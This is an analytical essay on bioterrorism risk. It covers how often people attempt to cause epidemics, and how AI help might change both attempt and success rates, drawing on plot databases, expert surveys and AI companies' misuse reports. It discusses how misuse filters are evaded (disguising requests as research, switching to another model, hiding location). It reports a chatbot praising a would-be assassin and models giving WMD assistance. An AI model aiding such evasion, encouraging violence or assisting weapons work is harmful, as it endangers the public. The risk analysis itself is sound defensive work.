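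Al-Qaeda and Islamic State have wanted to kill large numbers of people, but a contagious disease could also kill the people they claim to fight for. Righetti notes that both groups had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax rather than contagious diseases. United Nations monitors reported in 2026 that both groups had shown "a sustained interest" in chemical and biological weapons for several years but were struggling with the technical challenges, according to The Tribune's *India's ricin plot bust exposes ISIS push towards bioterrorism*.

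Aum Shinrikyo came closer to wanting an epidemic. The group expected an apocalypse, and Righetti describes its biological work as an effort to trigger one. Yet it worked on botulinum toxin and anthrax, neither of which causes a contagious epidemic. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that Aum had fewer than two dozen technical members and that its biological attacks failed. Aum may have chosen these agents because it thought it could make them, so the choice does not show whether it would have preferred something contagious.

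Rose Hadshar looked at every organisation she could find that had pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons between 1970 and 2024, and judged whether each would have sought a pandemic agent if synthetic biology had made it feasible. Aum was the only strong case. She classed six others as "maybes", including al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

Wanting to hurt people with a biological agent is much more common than wanting to cause an epidemic. The University of Maryland keeps a database of incidents in which non-state actors pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Righetti counts 48 cases in it between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents, but 35 of those involved toxins, which cannot spread from one victim to another. Even if everyone in the other 13 cases wanted an epidemic, treating all 48 as evidence of that aim would overstate the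 number of such cases almost fourfold.

Nearly all the experts Righetti consulted thought the wish to cause an epidemic was exceptionally rare. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which they can get with far less work using bombs and guns. But an attacker might choose a disease precisely because nobody has done it before. Lone actors may also have fewer allies to protect, and some people who hate humanity or want a smaller human population have written approvingly about new diseases. Several of the experts thought an attempt could plausibly happen once in a generation.

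### Governments that hold back

Governments have had far more capability than any of these groups. CSIS reports that during the Second World War the American biological weapons programme employed about 4,500 people and Japan's employed about 3,000. Japan used plague against Chinese cities, but the United States never used its biological weapons in war, and President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969.

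Since then, the main restraints on governments have been on intent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or possessing such weapons. A government that used one would also risk retaliation, and a contagious disease might reach its own population. These restraints leave a country's laboratories and scientists in place, so a change of policy could raise the risk from a capable state much faster than a terrorist group could learn to make a weapon.

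The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly kept a huge programme. This shows that a treaty does not guarantee restraint, but also that a government may want to possess a weapon without wanting to use it. An analyst estimating an attempt rate for governments therefore has to decide whether to count programmes or attacks. Counting programmes would give a much higher rate and would describe a different danger.

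### Plots reported in 2025 and 2026

Recent cases follow the older pattern. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men. Prosecutors charged them in May 2026 with planning to poison people in public places with ricin. According to The Indian Express's *NIA files chargesheet in Gujarat Ricin bioterror plot* (2026), investigators allege that a foreign handler linked to Islamic State promised to make the doctor the group's leader for South Asia. If the allegations are true, the men wanted mass casualties, and the doctor may also have wanted status. Nothing in the charges suggests that they wanted to start an epidemic.

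Phillips (2026) reported in October, in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, that a US federal grand jury had indicted a 34-year-old Ohio man for possessing ricin. The charge is unproven. The man already had a conviction over a 2012 plot to bomb a bridge, according to WHIO-TV's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026). If he is guilty, he may have still wanted to do harm but switched weapons. An analyst who counted only people with a history of interest in biology would not have included him.

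Other cases are hard to classify. In June 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over the smuggling of a crop fungus that scientists have described as a potential weapon against agriculture. The Washington Times (2025) listed charges of conspiracy, making false statements and visa fraud, none of which requires an intent to attack anyone. Whether the case belongs in a count of biological plots depends on what the two intended, and intent is what an analyst would be using the count to estimate.

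### Four ways to estimate an attempt rate

To turn cases into a rate, an analyst divides the number of attempts by the person-years in which people could have made them. For example, six attempts among twenty million people over thirty years, or 600 million person-years, would be a rate of 0.01 attempts per million people per year.

The analyst also has to define an attempt. Righetti distinguishes people who would tell a survey that a pandemic would be good, people who would press a button to start one, and people who would take real steps towards making a pathogen. He counts only those in the last group who meet his threshold of a month's effort, and uses four methods to estimate how common they are.

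| Method | Attempts per million people a year | How Righetti treats the result |
|---|---|---|
| Past plots | About 0.01 (science graduates) | A rough estimate |
| Other rare violence | About 0.1 | A rough estimate |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Probably too low |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 1 to 100 (biology PhDs); 0.01 to 100 (science graduates) | Probably too high |

To estimate a rate from past plots, Righetti starts with the 13 cases in the Maryland database that did not involve toxins. He assumes about half the people involved had degrees, and divides by 21 million graduates and 30 years, which gives 0.01 per million graduates per year. Some of these people would not have wanted an epidemic, but the database also misses people who did, and he assumes the two errors roughly cancel.

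His main text reaches the same figure by a different calculation, but that calculation is inconsistent. He assumes two relevant attempts by science graduates in thirty years and treats this as two per 200 million person-years. His own figure of about 20 million science graduates would give 600 million person-years over that period, or about 0.003 attempts per million graduates a year.

For the second method, he looks at presidential assassination plots, mass shootings, serial killings and suicides by airline pilots who crashed their planes. He assumes that attempts at epidemic terrorism are about as common as publicly known plots by Americans to kill a US president. There have been 32 such plots since the Second World War, which he converts to 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million.

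This appears to be a mistake. An average of 175 million American adults over nearly eighty years comes to about 14 billion person-years, so the rate is one plot per 400 million person-years, as in his appendix. That is 0.0025 per million, about a fortieth of the figure in his main text. A rate of 0.1 per million would also make epidemic plots slightly more common than American mass shootings. He puts the rate of mass shootings at about 0.08 per million in his appendix, and believes epidemic plots are more than ten times rarer.

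Righetti starts the third method by estimating that between 0.05% and 0.5% of American adults hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmental views that could justify an epidemic in their extreme version. He multiplies this by the share who might support the extreme version, the share of extremists who commit violence in a year, and the share of that violence that would involve a pandemic. For the middle steps, he uses figures on jihadists, far-right extremists and environmental protesters.

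The median estimate is one attempt by an American every ten years, with a 90% range from about one every seven months to one every 180 years. He estimates the number of believers partly from the size of online forums, where some members are joking. He still thinks the method underestimates intent overall, because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people with personal motives.

The survey gives much higher rates. Experts and leading forecasters estimated what proportion of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. The typical expert's answer for people with relevant expertise was equivalent to 10 per million. Two answers implied 1 in 1,000, which Righetti calls absurd. Even if that rate applied only to the world's roughly 150,000 biology PhDs, 150 of them would be trying every year. People find it hard to choose sensibly between very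 small fractions, and some respondents may have misread the question.

Righetti chose rates of 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for others in his model. His ranges run from 0.03 to 3 per million for PhDs and from 0.003 to 0.3 for each of the other groups, so the top of every range is a hundred times the bottom. He gives PhDs a higher rate partly because they are more likely to know that such an attack is possible.

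These choices are high compared with most of Righetti's evidence. In his appendix, he averages the methods based on incidents and beliefs to get 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the rate he uses for science graduates. He doesn't explain the difference. Among 20 million graduates, the lower rate means one attempt every 50 years (he writes 25), and the higher rate means one every 20 months.

The central rates for all three groups imply about 65 attempts worldwide in a 25-year generation, whereas some of his experts had suggested one. His figures for persistence imply that only about five of those 65 people would keep going for a year, and part of the gap may arise because the experts were thinking only of attempts that serious.

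### Why the public record misleads

Righetti's higher rates could still be right if most attempts leave no public trace. At 0.03 per million, science graduates would have made about 18 attempts in thirty years. He counts roughly two, so about nine in ten would have to be missing from the record.

Some attempts to acquire biological weapons may never become public. A person who tries for six weeks, fails and gives up may never be noticed. Police may stop a plot and decide not to publicise it, and the FBI has said that state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they have dealt with themselves. Righetti counted about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than 10 people a year intend to use ricin. If they are right, fewer than one in thirty cases appear in the public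 record.

Even lists of public incidents differ. CNN's selective timeline has six American ricin incidents between October 2003 and April 2013, about twice Righetti's yearly rate. It leaves out the 2011 arrest of four men in Georgia over an alleged plot to release ricin. The FBI had been monitoring the group's meetings for months, according to The World's *Federal authorities thwart alleged ricin attack planned in Georgia* (2013). A list that focuses on poison people made or mailed will tend to miss such plots, although the plotters' intent may have been just as strong.

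But ricin may be a poor guide to how many plots to cause an epidemic are missing. The specialists' figure is an opinion, and Righetti doesn't describe the evidence behind it. Someone trying to make a virus needs more time and equipment than someone trying to poison a neighbour, so the authorities have more chances to notice, but the person also has more reasons to stop early.

It is also unclear when a person with a toxin should count as having attempted an attack. In 2011 the FBI arrested an Ohio man who had kept ricin in a coffee can for ten years. A jury convicted him of possessing it for use as a weapon, but he had not used it.

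Terrorism also comes in waves. Righetti cites research showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A thirty-year average would have been too low at the peak and too high in the years before it. If a new movement made causing epidemics part of its ideology, a rate based on past decades would be out of date before anyone had enough cases to revise it.

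Even a complete record would contain too few attempts to estimate their rate precisely. If there were exactly two attempts in thirty years, the true average could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per thirty years, a thirtyfold range due to chance alone.

The problem is worse for rarer events. Suppose one analyst thinks attempts happen once in 100 years and another thinks once in 10,000. The evidence would favour the second analyst by 20 to one only after about 300 years without an attempt, but a single attempt in a thirty-year record would favour the first by more than 70 to one. The estimate can therefore depend almost entirely on whether the analyst counts one ambiguous case, such as Aum Shinrikyo, as an attempt to cause an epidemic.

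### What AI developers can see

AI companies have evidence that earlier analysts lacked, because people who want help with a biological weapon may ask a chatbot for it. Hundreds of ChatGPT users have asked how to build biological weapons or make poisons since the summer of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (July 2026). OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

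OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated systems that block suspicious answers and pass some cases to human reviewers. It says the company may notify the police in "egregious cases". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that automated systems can pick up signs of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

People who ask a chatbot about biological weapons may be curious, researching a novel or school essay, or testing whether it will refuse, so hundreds of requests need not mean hundreds of would-be attackers. Because real attackers are so rare, even a very accurate filter would mostly flag other people.

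Suppose an AI system has 100 million users and three of them start a serious attempt this year, which is Righetti's rate for science graduates. A filter catches all three and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the others. It flags about 1,003 people, of whom 0.3% are attackers. If intent were ten times as common, the filter would flag about 1,030. That difference is smaller than the variation expected by chance, so the company could not tell from the number of flags whether it had three attackers or thirty, although the flags could still help it find them.

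Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail about fewer cases. It describes five in which people used the company's Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of this kind. All the people involved were working scientists, and the company wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

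The cases show that a request can reveal little about the user's intent. One user had Claude write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The proposed research was meant to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's safeguards did not block the request. But the company considers the knowledge equally useful for making a virus more dangerous, so the request could have come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons developer.

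In another case, Anthropic was suspicious because scientists who appeared to be civilians planned to alter a virus at a military research institute. They also reached Claude through a service that hid its users' location. The military connection is some evidence of a weapons purpose, though armies also study diseases to protect their soldiers. Hiding their location is weaker evidence, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, so any scientist there would have to evade its controls to use it, even for harmless work.

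Anthropic also argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since a more careful actor would present the work as ordinary research. If so, the users whose intent is easiest to see are also the least likely to succeed. A user may also not know the purpose of the work. Biopreparat, the organisation behind the Soviet programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

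Bans also don't give a reliable count of people. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and the operator of another service returned within days of a ban. That service also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't appear in any company's records.

Anthropic has published a larger sample for cyberattacks than for biology. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious activity over a year, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Its biology report gives five examples, which it chose because they were notable, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Anthropic also reports that users appealed against 52,000 bans of all kinds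 in the second half of 2025 and that it reversed 1,700 of them, about 3%. Anthropic decides these appeals on whether users broke the rules, and a user can break the rules on biology without wanting to hurt anyone.

Companies could publish more useful figures than the number of flagged requests. Given Righetti's one-month threshold, they could report how many users return to the subject for weeks after a refusal, and how many of those also ask about avoiding the police. Someone would still have to find out what those users were doing offline. When a company suspends an account and tells no one, it may prevent some harm, but nobody learns whether the user was serious.

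### What intelligence agencies could add

Governments can investigate people in ways that companies and academics can't. Righetti thinks agencies with private information may be able to narrow his ranges for the attempt rate. They know about some plots that never became public, and could check whether the specialists' figure for ricin is roughly correct. They would need help from local police, whose cases may never reach a national agency.

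Investigators could also follow up a sample of the users whom AI companies flag. If they investigated 1,000 people and found that two had taken real steps towards an attack, analysts could estimate how often a flag indicates intent. Combining sources would also help, because a worrying conversation followed by a suspicious order to a DNA supplier is much stronger evidence than either alone. However, Righetti cites research showing that some suppliers reject suspicious orders without reporting them. Many of the people investigated would be innocent, which is a reason to begin with a small sample and the most persistent users.

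Secret information does not guarantee a good estimate. Western agencies learned the scale of the Soviet programme largely from defectors, and before the 2003 invasion American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme. A lone actor who has told nobody, and who lacks a government's buildings, budget and staff, may be invisible even to an intelligence agency.

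Agencies could nevertheless publish totals without exposing sources or methods: how many people they investigated each year for seeking a biological agent, how many had taken practical steps, and how many wanted something contagious. If they had confirmed forty attempts over twenty years, analysts could estimate the rate of *detected* attempts to within about a third either way, whereas Righetti has to use hundredfold ranges. They would still have to estimate how many attempts the agencies had missed. A total of zero would also be informative, provided the agencies could show they would probably have noticed an attempt.

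## Does greater capability lead more people to try?

The marginal-risk equation multiplies an improvement in the success rate by a fixed attempt rate. This assumes that the same number of people will try when the weapon becomes easier to make, which may not be true. Better odds may attract people who already want to do harm, including people who would otherwise have used a different weapon. Publicity about a weapon may give people the idea of using it. An AI system might also encourage a violent plan or talk someone out of one.

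Intent can also affect capability. *Going Viral*, a 2022 CTC Sentinel article on COVID-19 and bioterrorism by Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, points out that a group's ideology can help or hinder it in acquiring skills. Aum Shinrikyo deliberately recruited some of Japan's most talented people, as Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026).

### Choosing between two weapons

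Suppose an attacker values a successful conventional attack, such as a bombing, at 1 and thinks it has a 50% chance of success. The same attacker values a successful biological attack at 20 but gives it only a 1% chance. (These numbers are invented.) Multiplying value by probability gives 0.5 for the bombing and 0.2 for the biological attack, so the attacker chooses the bombing. If an AI system raises the biological attack's chance of success to 5%, that option is worth 1.0 and the attacker switches to it.

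There is now one more biological attempt, so the attempt rate has risen although nobody has become more hostile. The attacker switches only when the chance of success passes 2.5%, so an improvement from 1% to 2% would double that chance without changing the attacker's choice.

A second attacker fears that a contagious disease would also kill the people they claim to fight for. This attacker values the harm to enemies at 20 and the harm to their own side at minus 30, for a total of minus 10.

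| Chance that the biological attack succeeds | Its worth to the first attacker | Its worth to the second attacker | Worth of the bombing to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 10 | −5 | 0.5 |

The second attacker would not try at any success rate, and would find a more reliable weapon even less attractive. Ackerman and his co-authors think most terrorist groups are in roughly this position with contagious diseases. The exceptions are groups that want to transform or destroy the whole world. RISE, a group in Chicago in the 1970s, hoped to kill most of humanity with biological weapons and repopulate the Earth with environmentalists.

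Few attackers make this calculation, but there is evidence that difficulty deters them. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of the plan for the September 2001 attacks because of "its scale and complexity". Bergen argues in CTC Sentinel that terrorists keep to familiar methods because those methods are easy. The man who shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group, yet he killed about ten times as many people as the 2001 anthrax letters did.

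If difficulty holds people back, reducing it should lead more of them to try. Habit may slow this effect, since an attacker who never considers biological weapons will not notice that they have become easier to make.

Some of the people who might switch have a technical education. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks. More than half had been to university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. Engineering, the most common subject, is of limited use for growing a virus, but AI developers worry about helping educated non-specialists like these.

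Switching can reduce the harm. If the first attacker wrongly believes AI has raised the chance of success to 5% when it is still 1%, they give up a bombing worth 0.5 on their own scale for an attack actually worth 0.2. The example also fits individuals better than large organisations, which can pursue several weapons at once. Islamic State used chlorine bombs dozens of times and made mustard gas while fighting a conventional war.

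### What past failures hide

When attackers choose their weapons, the record of past attacks can misrepresent how hard each weapon is to use. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with invented data on two kinds of attack. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
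| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both elite and ordinary attackers succeed about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. An analyst who has only the bottom row would conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed as B, but B looks harder only because ordinary attackers make nearly all the attempts at it. If the defenders then protected themselves against A and all the attackers switched to B, the number of successes would rise from 615 to about 1,030.

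Attack B could stand for a biological weapon. If mostly unskilled people have tried to make one, their failures are weak evidence of what would happen if skilled attackers switched to it. The real record is less misleading than the example because it includes some failures by well-equipped groups. Aum had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, and its biological attacks still failed.

### How fast attempts grow

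To estimate total risk, an analyst needs to know how the number of attempts changes with the success rate across many potential attackers. A simple assumption is that attempts grow in proportion to the success rate raised to some power, *k*. (This *k* is an exponent and is unrelated to the error factor in the earlier calculation of relative risk.) Since risk is attempts multiplied by the success rate, it grows as the success rate to the power 1 + *k*:

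**Risk after ÷ risk before = (success rate after ÷ success rate before)^(1 + *k*)**

The table shows what happens if an AI system makes success five times as likely.

| *k* | Attempts | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Fall to a fifth | Unchanged |
| 0 | Unchanged | 5 times as high |
| 0.3 | 1.6 times as many | 8 times as high |
| 1 | 5 times as many | 25 times as high |

The marginal-risk equation assumes that *k* is 0. If *k* is greater than 0, an uplift trial understates even the relative increase in risk, because the AI system raises the number of attempts as well as their chance of success.

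*k* depends on how widely people differ in the value they place on a biological attack. Someone whose alternative is a bombing worth 0.5 will switch to a biological attack if they value it at more than 0.5 divided by its chance of success. That threshold is 50 at a 1% chance and 10 at a 5% chance. If five times as many people have valuations above 10 as above 50, raising the chance from 1% to 5% increases attempts fivefold, and *k* is 1. If nearly everyone above 10 is also above 50, attempts hardly change and *k* is close to 0, because almost everyone who would try at 5% is committed enough to try at 1%.

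Brown and Cox describe another kind of attacker, who acts only when the chance of success reaches a fixed minimum. Patient attackers set a high minimum, so they wait longer and succeed more often. If people's minimums were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the number willing to act would be proportional to the chance of success, which would again make *k* equal to 1. But if everyone required a 20% chance, an increase from 1% to 11% would produce no new attempts, and a further increase to 20% would lead everyone to try. A single exponent would fit that pattern poorly, so an estimate of *k* based on small improvements may not hold for large ones.

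Righetti's model implies a *k* of about 0.3 for science graduates, because he assumes that their attempts double when their success rate rises elevenfold (log 2 ÷ log 11 ≈ 0.3). His figures for people with neither a biology PhD nor a science degree give about the same value. For biology PhDs, *k* is 0, because he leaves their attempt rate unchanged although their success rate doubles. If *k* were 0.3 for them too, their attempts would rise by a little over a fifth.

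Righetti's baseline figures imply a higher *k*. Without AI, PhDs are 20 times as likely to succeed as science graduates and attempt attacks 10 times as often, which gives a *k* of about 0.8. Comparing science graduates with the third group gives about 0.5. If science graduates' attempts responded that strongly to AI, they would make three to six times as many attempts instead of twice as many. But this comparison probably overstates *k*, because PhDs differ from other people in more than their chance of success, and Righetti gives them a higher attempt rate partly because they know more about such attacks.

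A *k* of 1 for every group seems too high. It would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic in his AI scenario to about 6.6%, compared with 0.8% if *k* were 0. Serious attempts worldwide would rise from fewer than three a year to about 27. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but it would be a drastic change in behaviour.

People can respond only to the odds they believe they have. Righetti thinks someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months' work and a 20% chance. Either belief could be wrong. If AI improves people's chances and nobody notices, the number of attempts stays the same. If people believe their chances are ten times better when nothing has changed, a *k* of 0.3 means the number of attempts doubles, and so does the risk.

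Better odds might also affect how long people persist. Righetti uses the same persistence figures for every group but says that PhDs, who expect to succeed, might make more attempts. An AI system that gave novices similar confidence could lead some of them to persist longer, and the people who persist longest account for most of the expected successes.

### When warnings spread the idea

The best-known evidence that publicity can attract attackers is a message attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda. CTC Sentinel (2010) quotes the message, which he sent to the group's military chief, Mohammed Atef, on 15 April 1999 after reading a book on biological and chemical weapons. Despite the danger of these weapons, he wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent warnings about how easily people could make them from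 common materials. The two men began a weapons programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

If Zawahiri's account is right, the warnings made al-Qaeda aware of the weapons and also led it to think they were easy to make. The second effect is like raising the attacker's estimated chance of success from 1% to 5% in the choice example. The weapons were not easy for al-Qaeda to make, so the warnings may have led it to waste some effort.

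The message is weaker evidence that warnings create a wish to kill on a large scale. Harmouch (2026) writes that years before the 2001 attacks, al-Qaeda's leaders regarded acquiring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an obligation, and that bin Laden called it a "Muslim religious duty". According to War on the Rocks, biological weapons seem to have been a priority for the group in the 1990s. The warnings may therefore have directed an existing ambition towards a particular weapon. Also, one man's explanation of how his organisation became interested can't show what it would have done without the warnings.

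A group can benefit from public fear without having a weapon. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Bergen thinks an earlier claim that the group had material for a nuclear bomb was almost certainly false. An attacker who mainly wants to frighten people may gain more from such a claim than from years of laboratory work, so greater publicity could produce threats and hoaxes without increasing the number of serious attempts.

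AI companies now issue warnings that resemble the ones Zawahiri mentioned. Bergen cites a June 2026 public warning by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI that some AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Such warnings may help governments prepare, but potential attackers also learn from them that expert help is available. Companies would encourage attackers less if they also explained which obstacles remain and how their safeguards work.

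### What COVID-19 showed

The COVID-19 pandemic gave biological harm more publicity than warnings do. Pool Re, a British terrorism reinsurer, and Cranfield University suggested that the pandemic might revive terrorists' interest in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Intelligent Insurer's *COVID-19 may lead to resurgence in biological terrorism*.

In RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022), John Parachini and Rohan Gunaratna studied how Islamic State and al-Qaeda responded to the pandemic. Righetti reads the study as evidence that the pandemic did not make biological weapons more salient to either group. According to its summary, the groups are unlikely to pursue such weapons because of "the difficulties involved and easier alternatives".

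This is useful evidence against the idea that seeing a disease kill millions is enough to make terrorists want biological weapons. It is much less reassuring about AI. The pandemic showed how much harm a virus can do, but it didn't make viruses much easier to produce. If these groups hold back because biological weapons are more difficult than bombs, an AI system that removed the difficulty would remove one of their reasons for restraint. So *k* could be large for success rates even if it is small for publicity.

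Ackerman and his co-authors also concluded in CTC Sentinel that the pandemic had changed little. They expected it to interest a few apocalyptic groups and discourage most others. They report that some extremists tried to spread the coronavirus through personal contact, in small, opportunistic attempts that needed no laboratory because the virus was already circulating. These attempts suggest that some people will use a disease when it takes almost no effort, even if they would never work for months to make one.

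Bioterrorism incidents are too rare for a count of them to show whether the pandemic made them more frequent. Of the more than 200,000 terrorist events in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019, only 38 involved biological weapons, or about three every four years. If the pandemic had doubled that rate, analysts would have expected about three incidents in two years instead of one or two, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

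The findings also concern organised groups more than individuals. Ackerman and his co-authors left people with personal grudges or delusions out of their main classification because their motives vary so much, although such motives appeared in about 17% of recorded bioterrorism incidents. These people are mostly lone actors, the kind of attacker that Righetti's model covers. They may have no supporters to protect, so a study of Islamic State gives little evidence of how they would respond to a pandemic or to an AI system.

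### Copying other attackers

Righetti also cites research suggesting that media reports of suicides and public shootings lead to further ones. He worries that coverage of a dangerous new virus, or a first attack, could inspire several people at once. Copying a shooting is easy where guns are easy to buy, but copying a virus attack would take months of work, and most people inspired by a news report would probably lose interest before finishing. An AI system that shortened the work would make biological attacks easier to copy.

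Greater capability could lead to more attempts through imitation, even if nobody considers their odds of success. Suppose, for illustration, that each successful attack inspires two further attempts and failures inspire none. If *s* is the success rate, each original attempt leads on average to 2*s* more, each of those to another 2*s*, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 2*s*) attempts, including the original. Raising the success rate from 1% to 11% would increase this total from 1.02 to 1.28, or by about a quarter.

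This effect begins only after somebody has succeeded. It also depends on how well the authorities respond. Ackerman and his co-authors quote an earlier warning that a failed response to an attack would encourage others. An estimate based on decades without a successful attack would leave the effect out.

### Could a chatbot change someone's mind?

An AI system might also affect intent directly. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says could make a violent fantasy seem reasonable. One that responds critically or suggests the user seek help might have the opposite effect.

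In December 2021 a young man with a loaded crossbow entered the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it replied admiringly. The exchange shows that a chatbot can encourage a violent plan, but we can't tell from it whether he would have gone there without that encouragement.

Even a tiny effect of this kind could matter, because so few people attempt biological attacks. In the earlier example, an AI system has 100 million users, three of whom would start a serious attempt this year anyway. If conversations with it led one more user in ten million to start, there would be ten more attempts, for a total of 13. Dissuading users could prevent at most three. Encouragement could therefore change the attempt rate more than discouragement could, although people who needed encouragement to start might also give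 up sooner.

Researchers would need about ten million participants in a trial to expect one extra attempt, so they could not measure such an effect by counting attempts. They could instead test whether talking to a chatbot makes people more or less sympathetic to violence, but they would then have to estimate how often a change of attitude leads to months of laboratory work. The existing evidence on extreme beliefs gives only a very rough idea of how often that happens.

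Reports of terrorists using AI mostly concern people who had already chosen violence. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026, which Bergen describes in CTC Sentinel. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. The study is evidence that AI can help committed attackers. The training might also persuade them that their odds have improved, because they may trust a colleague's demonstration more than a company's test results.

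Tests of whether AI models give harmful answers do not show whether those answers make people more likely to attempt an attack. Bergen cites research in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction, and a third gave what it called "real assistance". A useful answer could convince someone that an attack is feasible as well as raise their chance of success, while a refusal could end their interest or send them to another model. The tests do not capture these reactions because the testers have no intention of attacking anyone.

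An AI system might also make people overconfident. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI expressed more confidence, which was partly justified because their answers were also more accurate. But if would-be attackers' confidence rose faster than their ability, more of them would start and a smaller share would succeed. An accurate and candid assistant could instead lower a novice's confidence by telling them how likely the project is to fail.

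### Models in which the attacker chooses

Intelligent-adversary models, which the National Academies recommended in 2008, are meant to represent these reactions. The analyst specifies what attackers want and what they know, then works out what they would do. In 2010, Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley published such a model of bioterrorism, in which the defender invests in protection, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender then responds.

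Brown and Cox show that the best defence can depend on what the attacker knows. In one example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so defending heavily against B is best. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A when it wouldn't. Defending heavily against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending lightly against both saves 576,000.

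Brown and Cox also argue that better information for attackers can reduce the threat. If the attacker can find out in advance whether each of the two plans would work, there is a 28% chance that neither would and the attacker does nothing, so the probability of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. They describe this as the lowest risk to the defender, which is true only if risk means the probability of an attempt. Without this information, the attacker tries B, which works 60% of the time. An attacker who has the information uses only a plan that will work, so the probability of a *successful* attack rises from 60% to 72%.

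Attempts fall by 28% as the success rate rises from 60% to 100%, which makes the exponent *k* about −0.6. An AI system that helped attackers identify hopeless plans could have the same effect. Governments would see fewer attempts while the danger increased, so a drop in attempts after the release of a more capable model would not prove that the model was safe.

Published risk estimates can also influence attackers. An attacker who reads a government's ranking of likely attacks might avoid the ones at the top, expecting strong defences, which would make the ranking wrong. A less knowledgeable attacker might pick whichever attack the government considered most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right, but Brown and Cox point out that a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well as an expert one.

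Barry Ezell, who had defended the use of fixed probabilities, objected that Brown and Cox had not shown that their small examples would work in a full analysis of terrorism. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. That is correct, but their examples show only that fixed probabilities can mislead. Ezell could still reasonably ask how often they do so in practice and whether a model of the attacker's choices would predict any better.

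That is a serious difficulty for biological attacks. The calculation for plans A and B works because the attacker cares only about success and both sides know the initial odds. A real analyst would have to guess how much an attacker values an epidemic, how likely the attacker thinks success is, and which other weapons the attacker is considering. These quantities are just as hard to observe as the attempt rate they replace. Many models also assume that someone has already decided to attack, so they can predict a switch from bombs to viruses but not how many people will turn to violence.

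Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities that is consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. An analyst could treat *k* in the same way. If an AI system makes success five times as likely and *k* is between 0 and 1, risk rises by a factor of between 5 and 25. A safeguard that is justified by a fivefold increase is justified throughout that range, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate *k*. If the safeguard is justified only by a twentyfold increase, the decision depends on how plausible the analyst finds values of *k* near 1, and there have been too few real attempts to show whether *k* is that high.

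## Is it reasonable to assess capability and leave intent out?

The main practical argument for assessing capability alone is that AI companies can measure it and act on the results. A company can test whether its model helps people do dangerous biology. If the model helps too much, the company can retrain it, add filters or decide not to release it. But it cannot count the people who would like to cause an epidemic, and it can do little to change their minds.

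### The developers' reasoning

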